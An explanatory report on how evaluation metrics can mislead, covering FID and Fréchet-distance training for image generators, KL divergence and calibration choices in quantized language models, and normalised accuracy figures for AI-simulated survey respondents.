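| Generator | FID: original | FID: Inception only | Six-space average: original | Six-space average: Inception only | Six-space average: three spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 | 3.24 |
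| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 | 0.79 | 15.29 | 11.34 | 5.56 |

After Inception-only training, JiT-B's FID improved by almost 80% while its six-space average got 44% worse. The original JiT generators build an image in 50 steps and the retrained ones use only one, so some of the decline could come from the reduction in steps. The pMF and iMF generators used one step from the start, and Inception-only training improved both scores for them.

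The last column helps separate the effects of the two changes. When JiT-B went from 50 steps to one with three feature spaces in the loss, its six-space average improved to 5.53, so using a single step doesn't necessarily raise the average. The Inception-only retrained version has a better FID than the other (0.76 against 1.00), but its six-space average is four times as high. A vendor choosing between them by FID would pick the wrong one, unless the other five feature spaces are all misleading.

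### Visible damage with a better score

Two further experiments kept the number of steps unchanged. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B with adjustments 100 times their usual size to improve FID and the Inception Score, an older measure that uses the same network but not the real images. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the pictures had obvious flaws and unnatural colours, and the six-space average rose to 50.66.

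In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze pMF-B and searched for one fixed pattern of noise that would lower FID when added to every image it made. They found one that improved FID by 23%, from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the only change was visible noise that made the images worse. They call this Fréchet hacking.

In the same study, the Inception and CLIP ratios also diverged during ordinary training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one JiT-B run, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. A developer tracking only FID would have seen steady progress and kept training.

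### What people preferred

Training on a Fréchet distance can also produce better pictures. Yang and colleagues asked people to compare two 3-by-3 grids of images from the same ImageNet category and choose the one with higher visual fidelity, or call it a tie. The voters didn't know which generator had made which grid, and the left-right order was random. In comparisons between a retrained generator and its original, both started from the same random noise. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes, and a tie counted as half a vote for each side.

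People preferred the retrained images to the originals in all three generator families. For JiT, they preferred the retrained generator's one-step images to the original generator's 50-step images, which is a real gain in both speed and quality. They still preferred real photographs to images from every generator, including the best-liked one, a retrained pMF-H.

All the retrained generators in this study had trained on three feature spaces, so the votes don't show whether people would dislike images from a generator retrained on Inception alone. Yang and colleagues think those images look better than the originals but worse than images from newer feature spaces. This is their own judgment from sample pictures, though the six-space averages support the comparison with newer feature spaces.

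The votes are also less useful for choosing between the scores than they seem. Retraining pMF-H improved both its FID (from 2.29 to 0.77) and its six-space average (from 6.87 to 1.89), so either score would predict that voters prefer the retrained version. The scores predict different results only when the retrained generator is compared with real photographs. FID ranks the generator higher, while the six-space average ranks the photographs higher, as the voters did.

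Only seventeen people voted, each about 170 times, so a few with unusual tastes could have affected the result. The question was about fidelity, so the vote didn't test variety. The researchers also ran every generator at the settings that gave its best FID, which may not be the settings that make the best-looking pictures.

### Settings that improve pictures and worsen FID

Lee and Kim studied this last problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. They generated images for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image, and a stronger guidance setting makes the image match its caption better. Both changes raised ImageReward, an automatic score that estimates how much people would like an image, but made FID worse.

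To find out why, Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance into parts. Think of the real features as a bell curve in many dimensions, and of the cheapest way to shift and stretch it into the bell curve for the generated features. This moves each point *x* to a new point *T(x)*. For any direction *w* of length 1 in feature space, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared movement along that direction:

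$$FD(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

The parts of the distance along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the ordinary Fréchet distance. If two bell curves have the same shape but their centres differ by 3 in one direction and by 1 in a perpendicular direction, the total is 3² + 1² = 10, and 90% of it comes from the first direction.

With 50 steps the generator's FID was 14.6, and a single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. The researchers compared this direction with 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness or the number of objects, and the best match was simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of one clear subject. The generated images were already simpler than COCO's photographs, and extra steps made them simpler still. This direction accounted for about two thirds of the rise in FID between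 15 and 50 steps. The match with simplicity is approximate, since the simplicity concept measured on its own accounted for about two fifths of the rise.

FID is working properly here, since it compares distributions of images and should reflect the fact that real everyday photographs are more cluttered than the generated ones. That difference might matter to someone who needs realistic street scenes, but not to someone who wants pictures of single products on a plain background. Still, a vendor can improve its published FID on COCO by running fewer steps, which also saves money but makes each image slightly worse.

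Whether the score rises or falls depends on the reference collection. When Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with six collections, extra steps raised FID on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, lowered it on two collections of faces, and left it almost unchanged on MJHQ30K, a set of attractive images. The extra steps shifted the generated images in a similar direction each time, towards the face portraits and away from the busier photographs.

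The choice of feature network can matter just as much. Video developers use a version of the Fréchet distance with features from I3D, a network that recognises human actions. Lee and Kim blurred real clips, applying either the same blur to every frame or a new random blur to each frame, which makes the clip flicker. At the harshest setting, the flickering clips were only 1.07 times as far from the originals as the steady ones when measured with I3D features, but 2.77 times as far with features from another network, VideoMAE-v2. Flicker would therefore hurt a video generator's score much less with I3D features than with VideoMAE-v2 features.

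### An opponent that keeps learning

If a fixed feature space has blind spots, a generator that trains on it for long enough will probably find them. In *AdvFD*, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that changes during training. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in the three fixed spaces and the extra one, and updating the extra network to maximize the distance between real and generated images, which exposes differences that the fixed spaces miss. The idea comes from GANs, with a feature space in place of the discriminator's output.

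The extra network can increase the Fréchet distance by a factor of 100 just by multiplying all its features by 10, which adds no new information about the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features at each stage so that those of the real images always have roughly the same spread in every direction. Without this rescaling, JiT-B's FID went to 10.69 and its six-space average to 58.50.

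With the rescaling, the method beat plain FD-loss on every generator they tried. To check that it hadn't just fitted the training spaces better, they also averaged the ratios over the three spaces that neither method trains on directly (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). This held-out average fell from 8.45 to 6.03 for JiT-B and from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L. For pMF-H, which was already good, it fell only from 2.69 to 2.50.

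Two control experiments suggest that the extra network helps because it learns. Training plain FD-loss for longer, to match the computing time, didn't help, and neither did adding the network in frozen form. However, both controls also made FID itself worse, at 1.71 and 1.62 against 1.00, although Inception was one of the spaces in the loss. A generator that exploits a blind spot should score better on its target, so something else, perhaps unstable training, must have gone wrong in those runs.

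Gao and colleagues also tried two existing remedies. One, a form of guidance called DMD, worsened FID from 1.00 to 1.77 but improved the held-out average from 8.45 to 6.75. A developer who judged by FID would have rejected it. Gao and colleagues support their own method with automatic scores and sample pictures, but no human vote. Because that method is itself based on Fréchet distance, its good Fréchet scores don't yet show that people will prefer its images.

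### Does averaging feature spaces solve the problem?

Averaging across networks makes the score harder to game, because a noise pattern that fools Inception is unlikely to fool five other networks trained differently. The six-space average also caught the stress test that FID missed. Yang and colleagues present it as a more robust automatic measure than FID but say it doesn't replace human judgement.

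But their three-space training uses half of the six spaces in the average, so part of the improvement again comes from training on the test. Averaging their published ratios separately for the three spaces used in training and the other three shows how large that part is.

| Generator | Three training spaces: before | After | Three held-out spaces: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 7.65 | 1.09 | 6.09 | 2.69 |
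| JiT-H | 6.25 | 0.85 | 9.07 | 4.44 |
| iMF-XL | 8.07 | 1.70 | 8.72 | 3.20 |

The ratios fell by about 80% to 85% in the spaces used for training and by about 50% to 65% in the held-out spaces. The held-out drop is good evidence that the images improved, but the training spaces overstate the improvement. A vendor who averaged only over the training spaces could announce that JiT-H, at 0.85, is closer to ImageNet than real photographs are, which is the FID paradox with three networks instead of one.

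In the average, ratios below 1 can offset bad ones, so a generator with a ratio of 0 in five spaces and 6 in the last would tie with real photographs. The spaces also contribute unequally in practice: for the original pMF-H, SigLIP2 and CLIP make up 66% of the total and Inception 3%, so a vendor gains most by working on SigLIP2 and CLIP. The average can also hide disagreement between spaces. When Inception-only training made JiT-H's average worse, three of the six ratios improved, including CLIP's, but large rises in MAE and SigLIP2 outweighed them.

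All six distances also depend only on means and covariances. The six networks have 7,296 features in total, so by Berthet and colleagues' result, 14,592 suitably weighted points in the combined feature space would be enough to match the reference in all six at once. Finding real pictures with those features would be much harder than doing so for Inception alone. Copying the training photographs is easier, and it gives a low average distance however many feature spaces the average covers.

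Reporting held-out spaces separately is better than averaging all spaces together, and the practice seems to be spreading. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports the six-space average alongside one that leaves out a single training space and another that leaves out all three. But held-out spaces vary in how independent they are of the training spaces. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP2 alone, its CLIP ratio fell from 23.30 to 10.84, while training on Inception alone lowered it only to 21.07. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned similar tasks, so CLIP is a weaker check on a generator trained on SigLIP2 than the label "held out" suggests.

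Even a properly held-out average needs careful reading. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) froze a generator that fills in an image patch by patch, normally in random order, and trained a second network to choose the order, rewarding it for images that would lower FID. FID fell by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78, while the average ratio over the five other spaces fell by 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28. Erbach and colleagues take the 3% fall as a sign that the gain isn't only over-optimisation, and strictly speaking they are right. But they also tested a cruder method that keeps the random order and erases and redraws 32 patches along the way. Its FID is much worse than the learned order's, at 3.80, but its average over the other five spaces is better, at 12.82.

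## How can a compressed language model look closer to the original than it is?

KL divergence doesn't miss differences the way FID can, because it compares the compressed language model's probabilities with the original's for every possible next token. But the result depends on the test text someone chooses, and the published figure is usually an average over thousands of positions in that text.

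### Rounding the weights

Developers usually publish a language model's weights at 16 bits each, and a quantization program rounds them. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models and competes with other uploaders, describes a simple 4-bit format. The program divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale *s* for each block and replaces each weight with a small whole number *q*. When the model runs, the software approximates each weight as *q* × *s*. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.2. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to a family of open models, the 27-billion-weight version needs 56 GB of memory at 16 bits and 17 to 19 GB at 4 bits.

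Rounding some weights harms a model more than rounding others. To find out which weights matter most, many uploaders run calibration data through the original model and record how strongly its parts respond. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe this data as a small set of unlabeled examples. The quantization program uses the recorded responses to round the more important weights more carefully.

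### Why accuracy was not enough

Vendors used to show that a compressed model was sound by running it on the same benchmarks as the original and comparing the scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that this misses many changed answers. They compressed chat models with six quantization schemes and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, an 8-bit one, had a negligible number of flips.

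The two kinds of flip cancel out, even though there are more ways to get a question wrong than right, because models are less sure of their wrong answers. When Llama2-70b answered MMLU questions correctly, its first choice led its second by 0.758 in probability on average. When it was wrong, the average lead was only 0.434, so a small disturbance could more easily change the answer.

One 4-bit compression scheme changed 6.0% of Llama2-13b's right answers on MMLU and 14.6% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model with those rates starts with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. It loses 30 right answers and changes 73 wrong ones. If 30 of those 73 become right, slightly more than the one in three expected from guessing, accuracy stays at 50%. But 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong, and another 43 have changed from one wrong option to another, which Dutta and colleagues don't count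 as flips.

Perplexity, an older measure of how well a model predicts a text, has the same weakness. It depends on the average log probability the model gives to the words in the text, so doubling one word's probability offsets halving another's. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so differences can't cancel in this way. On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL divergence and flips was 0.981.

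A user who only needs the exam answers might reasonably ignore flips. But Dutta and colleagues argue that most people use these models to write free text, and they report that models with many flips did significantly worse in a test of 80 two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Unsloth cites their paper as its reason for reporting KL divergence.

### What the average conceals

The published score is the average divergence over all *T* positions in the test text, where *p<sub>t</sub>* and *q<sub>t</sub>* are the original's and the compressed model's next-token probabilities at position *t*:

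$$\overline{KL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Suppose one 100-token text has a divergence of 0.01 at every position, and another has a divergence of 1 at a single position and none elsewhere. Both average 0.01. But the compressed model can differ from the original at only one position in the second text, while in the first it could pick a different token wherever the original's top two choices were close.

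Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. At the same KL divergence, the share of positions where it changed was 1.6 to 2.6 times as high on continuations of Wikipedia excerpts as on school maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

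KL divergence works well for comparing compressed copies of one model on one text. Among pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, it misordered only 0.2%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, KL misordered 10.8% of pairs, while total variation misordered only 1.3%. Total variation was also close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio recommends total variation for comparisons between reports, though few reports give it.

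An average also reveals little about the worst positions. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* covers files in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. One 4-bit file has a mean divergence of 0.0137, but its divergence exceeds 0.41 at one position in a thousand. Unsloth publishes both figures. An uploader who publishes only the mean leaves out the rare large errors, which may matter a great deal in code, where one wrong character can break the program.

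### Calibrating on text like the test text

Unsloth says that most published KL figures are measured on Wikipedia articles, and that most uploaders also calibrate on text that includes Wikipedia. The rounding is then most accurate for the weights that matter most for encyclopaedia prose. Unsloth reports that models compressed this way overfit and score better on Wikipedia tests than they otherwise would. The samples can also match in length, since the usual test and much of the calibration text are split into 512-token pieces.

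Wikipedia is free, clean and familiar, so an uploader might use it both to calibrate a compressed model and to test it, without considering the overlap. The allegation that uploaders do this helps Unsloth, which calibrates on long chats and examples of tool use and cites the overlap to explain why its own files sometimes have worse perplexity. Unsloth doesn't say how large the effect is.

Other research suggests that the choice of calibration data affects task performance, but often only modestly. Williams and Aletras found substantial variation in task results across calibration sets. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) found quantization less sensitive than pruning, which removes weights altogether. For the small model Gemma 2B, the accuracy gap between the best and worst calibration sources was 0.6% and 2.0% with two quantization methods, compared with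 3.2% and 7.5% with two pruning methods. Even calibrating on random words reduced the accuracy of Phi-2, another small model, by less than 1% under quantization. By Dutta and colleagues' argument, these accuracy figures could hide larger changes in individual answers. Even a small advantage can decide the ranking when uploaders' KL scores differ only in the second or third decimal place.

Unsloth appears to have compared its earlier method, Dynamic 2.0, with the standard one by calibrating both on the same community datasets and testing both on Wikipedia. Using the same datasets makes the comparison fairer, but both scores may still be too good because the datasets contain some Wikipedia text.

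The smallest Dynamic 2.0 file scored 0.973 against 1.036 for its standard counterpart (lower is better), but its larger size could account for the whole improvement. It takes up 6.06 GB, against 5.83 GB for the standard file. The next standard file, at 6.33 GB, scored 0.832. Linear interpolation between the two standard files gives a score of about 0.94 at 6.06 GB, which is slightly better than the Dynamic file's score.

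The better remedy is to test on text unlike the calibration data. For its newer method, Dynamic 3.0, Unsloth says it used entirely different datasets for calibration and testing and removed as much leakage as it could. On unseen Wikipedia text and code, the new method clearly beat the old one for small files but not for large ones, so Unsloth kept the old method for the large files. A vendor that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out this mixed result. Still, Unsloth chose the test text, and outsiders would need the calibration text to check that the two don't overlap. The importance file that Unsloth publishes contains statistics computed from the calibration text, not the text itself.

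### Short and easy passages

A vendor can get a lower KL score without any overlap by choosing predictable text. After "the capital of France is" or "once upon a", both models will be nearly certain of the next token, and rounding will change little. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding that positions with high divergence tend to be those where many next tokens are plausible.

Suppose the divergence is 0.001 at easy positions and 0.3 at hard ones. The average is then 0.031 on a text where 10% of positions are hard, and 0.007 on one where 2% are. A vendor who switches from the first text to the second can report a 77% improvement without changing the compressed model.

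Unsloth's own results for one 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B vary nearly as much:

| Test text | Mean KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish | 0.012–0.016 | 94–95% |
| Chinese | 0.016 | 93.6% |
| Code | 0.026 | 96.7% |
| Chat | 0.058 | 92.2% |

The chat score is almost five times the lowest one. Code has a worse divergence than Chinese but better agreement on the most likely token, so a vendor could call either the stronger result. Unsloth publishes the whole table, so buyers can look up the results for the kind of text they care about.

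A compressed model can also look closer to the original when the test inputs are short. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, the method behind a series of outside tests, uses about 250,000 tokens of coding, chat, tool use, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents, with inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens. According to localbench, most other tests use Wikipedia text with about 2,048 tokens of context, which is much easier, and a common 4-bit format scores 0.01 to 0.03 on them.

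The harder test produces much higher divergence. In localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, even the 8-bit files had a divergence of 0.466 on long documents and 0.222 on non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.069 on science. Unsloth's largest 8-bit file for a Qwen3.5 model scored 0.0026 in Unsloth's own test. Some of that gap must come from the different models. The calculation also differs, because localbench uses only each model's 40 most likely tokens and estimates a value when a token is missing from one list. But neither difference explains why localbench's long-document figure is nearly seven times its science figure, since both come from the same model and calculation.

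The kind of text on which a compressed model stays closest to the original varies from model to model. Non-Latin scripts were among the worst categories for Gemma 4, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were among the best for Unsloth's version of Qwen3.8. A vendor can try several texts to find the one that makes its product look best.

### Optimizing the divergence itself

Uploaders also use KL divergence to design their files. Unsloth tried 121 configurations of one Qwen3.5 model, compressing different parts by different amounts, and used the divergence to find which parts could be compressed with little effect. In March 2026 it changed its method specifically to lower the largest divergence at any single position. For the 4-bit file, that maximum fell from 5.89 to 2.88, while the file grew from 19.2 to 20.7 GB. The 2-bit and 3-bit files improved by much less, but they also got smaller. This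 is ordinary engineering, and Unsloth published the results for all the configurations. But choosing files by a noisy measure can favor ones that scored well by chance, especially when the measure is a maximum that depends on one token.

Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Distillation, a related method, trains the compressed model to reproduce the original's probabilities, often with KL divergence as the loss. This resembles training an image generator on FID and carries a similar risk that the model will match the original less closely on text outside the training data. Unsloth uses neither method for its own files and argues that overfitting is therefore less of a concern.

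The improvement from quantization-aware training can be real but smaller than it looks. Felicio found that for versions of Gemma 3 trained this way, KL divergence was 29% to 57% of its level after ordinary quantization, but the share of changed tokens was still 55% to 77% of its level after ordinary quantization.

Felicio's explanation is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, while the gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to it. If the disturbance halves, the divergence falls to a quarter, but the number of changed tokens falls only to about half. The square roots of 0.29 and 0.57 are 0.54 and 0.75, close to what Felicio measured. This holds however the vendor lowers the divergence. An uploader who cuts the divergence from 0.05 to 0.03 can announce a 40% improvement, but a user should expect only about 23% fewer changed tokens.

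Sometimes a KL divergence near zero is accurate because the compressed model really does match the original. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained it with quantization in mind and released most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Unsloth repacked those weights without rounding them again and found all 1,328 blocks of numbers identical to the official ones. The KL divergence is about zero and would be on any text.

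### From one token to thirty-two

Many vendors also report how often the compressed model and the original have the same most likely next token. Unsloth calls this "top-1 accuracy" and advertises a 9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B that retains 82.5% while being 83.5% smaller. This means that the two models' most likely tokens differ at more than one position in six. A buyer could misread it as meaning that the compressed model gets 82.5% as many questions right as the original.

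This measure also excludes the effect of an error on later words. Both models read the same text at every position, so if the compressed model would have gotten the fifth word wrong, the scorer still gives it the correct fifth word before checking the sixth, whereas in use the model has to continue from its own mistake.

If the compressed model agrees with the original at each token with probability *a*, independently of the other tokens, it reproduces the next *n* tokens exactly with probability *a<sup>n</sup>*. For 32 tokens, that probability is 0.72 at 99% agreement, 0.19 at 95%, and about 0.0002 at 77%.

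Real errors aren't independent; Felicio found that disagreements cluster. Suppose a compressed model agrees with the original on every token for half of all prompts and on 90% of tokens for the rest. Its average agreement is 95%, but it reproduces 32 tokens in a row for about 52% of prompts, compared with the 19% given by the simple formula. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate how often the outputs match when prompts are varied.

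In 2026, Unsloth introduced a longer test called Divergence-300. It used 300 prompts drawn from coding and maths benchmarks, non-Latin text and long documents, none of which were in Unsloth's calibration data. Each model wrote 32 tokens per prompt, always choosing its most likely next token, and Unsloth compared the output with the original model's. One heavily compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the original on about 77% of single tokens but scored 8% on this test.

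Unsloth's written description doesn't define what the 8% counts. It could be the share of prompts for which all 32 tokens matched, which would mean that 24 of the 300 passed. But if errors were independent, 77% agreement would yield less than a tenth of one passing prompt on average, so the errors would have to be very strongly clustered, or these prompts much easier than the text behind the 77%. The 8% could also be the average share of the 32 tokens that the model got through before its first difference. With independent errors, that would be 3.3 tokens, or about 10%, which is much closer to 8%. This arithmetic makes the second reading more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The two readings describe very different products, and a rival trying to reproduce the test would have to guess which one Unsloth meant.

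A low score on either reading doesn't mean the remaining answers were wrong. A model that writes "the result is" where the original wrote "the answer is" fails at the second word but may still be right. However, Unsloth also reports loops, empty replies and broken tool calls at this level of compression, and advises against using its 1-bit files of this model for tasks that need tools. Unsloth published a test that makes some of its own files look bad, which counts in its favour. But it is still the vendor's own test, and Unsloth also uses it as evidence that the new method doesn't overfit.

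### What outside tests found

Outside tests partly confirm Unsloth's claims about its files. Localbench compared 53 Gemma 4 files from four uploaders. Eight of Unsloth's nine "dynamic" files were the best for their size, meaning that no smaller file had a lower divergence. But Unsloth shared the top places with another uploader, bartowski, and neither was ahead at every size. At 8 bits, the standard files from all four uploaders were identical.

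This agreement is informative because localbench used its own text, which was very different from the usual Wikipedia passages. If Unsloth's good scores had come only from overfitting to a familiar test, they should have disappeared here. The test wasn't completely independent of the vendor, since localbench used Unsloth's 16-bit file as the original, but that file is a lossless copy. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) later extended the same method to 87 files from seven uploaders.

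Unsloth's files don't always perform best in its own figures. In its Qwen3.5 table, a 16.4 GB file from a rival, AesSedai, has a mean divergence of 0.0235 from the original model, while an 18.2 GB Unsloth file has a mean divergence of 0.0272.

Task tests measure how well a compressed model does particular jobs. Marie (2026) argues in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method* that differences in KL divergence are very hard to interpret because they don't show how much worse a model is at any particular job. Marie gave compressed Qwen3.5 models 750 to 998 questions on coding, science, general knowledge and maths, then reported the increase in errors. A model that falls from 90% to 85% accuracy makes 15 errors per hundred questions instead of 10, an increase of 50%.

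The choice of questions also mattered, because even 2-bit files stayed roughly stable on the easier maths problems, while losses appeared quickly in general knowledge and harder reasoning. Marie concluded that 4-bit files were generally very safe and that people should avoid 2-bit files, except for the largest, 397-billion-weight model, which tolerated compression well. Marie also warned that fewer than 1,000 questions are too few for certainty and that changes of about 10% in the number of errors mean little.

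A compressed model with a lower KL divergence from the original can still do worse on tasks. Unsloth cites an earlier test by Marie in which Unsloth's 2-bit version of MiniMax-M2.5 beat a 3-bit file from AesSedai on coding and general knowledge, although the AesSedai file was 11 GB larger and had a lower divergence. Unsloth has an interest in this example, and the result may be partly due to chance. But Felicio found a much bigger discrepancy under controlled conditions. Two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on school maths problems, 0.10, and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

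## How can simulated survey respondents be reported as matching real people?

People don't always answer the same survey question the same way, so their answers are not an exact reference for a simulator. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and about one answer in five changed. Researchers often divide a simulator's score by a measure of human consistency, so that it isn't unfairly marked down for missing answers that people don't repeat themselves. The 85% and 90% accuracy figures that circulate widely in this market both come from such a division, so neither is the percentage of simulated answers that were right.

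### Building a synthetic respondent

The cheapest way to simulate a survey is to tell a general-purpose language model to answer as, say, a 52-year-old electrician in Ohio, and repeat this with other profiles until the panel has the right mix of ages, regions and incomes. Some vendors instead build "digital twins" of real people by putting each person's interview transcript or earlier survey answers into the prompt. Others train the model on past surveys.

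A scorer can compare each simulated respondent's answers with those of the real person it models, the panel's percentages with those of a real survey, or broader patterns such as which products people prefer. Good results on one comparison don't guarantee good results on the others. If the answers of a perfect panel were shuffled at random among its members, its percentages would still match the survey, but each member's answers would no longer predict those of the person it models.

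*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers an explanation for why the evidence on these panels looks so mixed. Models' answers are much closer to what a profile suggests than the answers of real people with that profile. Simulated churchgoing farmers keep giving the typical churchgoing farmer's answer, so a panel reproduces the differences between farmers and students but not the disagreements among farmers.

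Giving a model a respondent's profile doesn't reliably make its answers closer to real people's. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two open models' answers with more than 70,000 American answers from the World Values Survey. Profiles didn't clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but those for a few questions and some under-represented groups were badly distorted.

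### Where the 85% comes from

The 85% figure comes from a study by Park and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a language model given their interview transcripts tried to predict their answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that 85% is a normalised figure, calculated by dividing the model's agreement with the participants by the participants' agreement with their own answers two weeks later.

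In the revised 2026 version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins chose the same answer as their person 69.4% of the time over 150 questions. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 87%. With the same human consistency, a ratio of 85% would mean raw agreement of about 68%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes twins built from more than 2,000 people's survey answers, whose raw accuracy of 72% became 88% through the same calculation.

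The table applies the division to several methods from the revised study. The last column shows how much of the gap in raw agreement between the first and last rows each method closes.

| Method of prediction | Raw agreement | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
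| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A simulator that predicts the most popular answer for every participant still scores 75%, even though it makes no distinction between people. Using demographic profiles barely improves that score.

The top of the scale is also misleading, because human consistency isn't a true ceiling. Suppose a woman would say yes 80% of the time and no otherwise, and each answer is a fresh draw. Her two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, or 118% of her own consistency. In general, if she gives answer *x* with probability *p(x)*,

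$$\text{her own consistency}=\sum_x p(x)^2\ \le\ \max_x p(x)=\text{the best possible prediction}$$

People who remember their first answer will repeat it more often than this, so the real discrepancy is probably smaller. But a vendor can reach 100% without its simulated respondents matching people perfectly.

Park and colleagues publish the raw figures, so the Stanford result isn't a trick, and closing two thirds of the gap is a substantial achievement. A standard statistical model that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6%. Twins with interview and survey answers did slightly better without seeing any of those participants' answers. The gain didn't extend to games played for real money, where these twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average and twins with only demographics missed by 0.27.

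### Where the 90% comes from

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) draws on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated ideas for personal care products. The researchers came from the consultancy PyMC Labs and from Colgate-Palmolive. Each participant saw one idea and rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave a language model each participant's demographic details, showed it the same idea and asked the same question.

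The method lets the model reply in its own words. A second model turns the reply into a list of numbers and compares it with five reference statements, one for each rating. The closer a statement is to the reply, the more probability its rating receives. A lukewarm reply might therefore count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4.

To get the 90%, the researchers calculated each product's average rating among simulated and real consumers, then correlated the two across the 57 products. With GPT-4o, the raw correlation was 0.72. They divided this by the correlation between the average ratings from random halves of each survey's real respondents, which works out at roughly 0.80. The researchers call the result "90% of human test–retest reliability", although nobody took a survey twice. A correlation of 0.72 means the simulated averages account for about half of the variation in the human ones.

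Scores can also exceed 100% with this divisor, because both human halves contain sampling noise, while a simulated panel can average much of its own away. A panel that exactly matched every product's true appeal would have a correlation of √0.80, or 0.89, with one human half and would score 0.89/0.80, or about 112%.

The paper's comparisons show that one of these figures can reveal little on its own. The researchers also measured how well each survey's whole distribution matched, calculated as one minus the largest gap between the two sets of cumulative shares.

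| Panel | Ranking products (correlation ratio) | Matching distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 82% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, free text and reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, free text, no demographics | 16% | 0.91 |

When GPT-4o had to give a number, it nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. It still scored 82% on ranking the products because its rare 2s and 4s tended to fall on the right ones. Gemini without demographic details rated all the products about equally. Results in the real surveys also varied little between products, so Gemini scored 91% on matching their distributions, higher than any panel that could rank the products. Its ranking score was 50%, even with the most favourable set of reference statements. A vendor could truthfully advertise 82% for the GPT-4o panel or 91% for the Gemini one.

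The free-text method did well on both measures, which is the paper's real contribution. A standard statistical model trained on half the surveys had a ranking score of 65% on the other half, against 88% for the language model. But the researchers wrote their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the statements would work on other surveys. A single trial on a different question, with new statements, gave 82%.

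### Right order, wrong size

Correlation does not measure whether predictions are the right size. If three advertisements really raise support by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a simulator predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is twice the true value. In a milder case, Maier and colleagues' simulated product averages had a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the human averages, so weak products scored lower with simulated respondents than with real ones.

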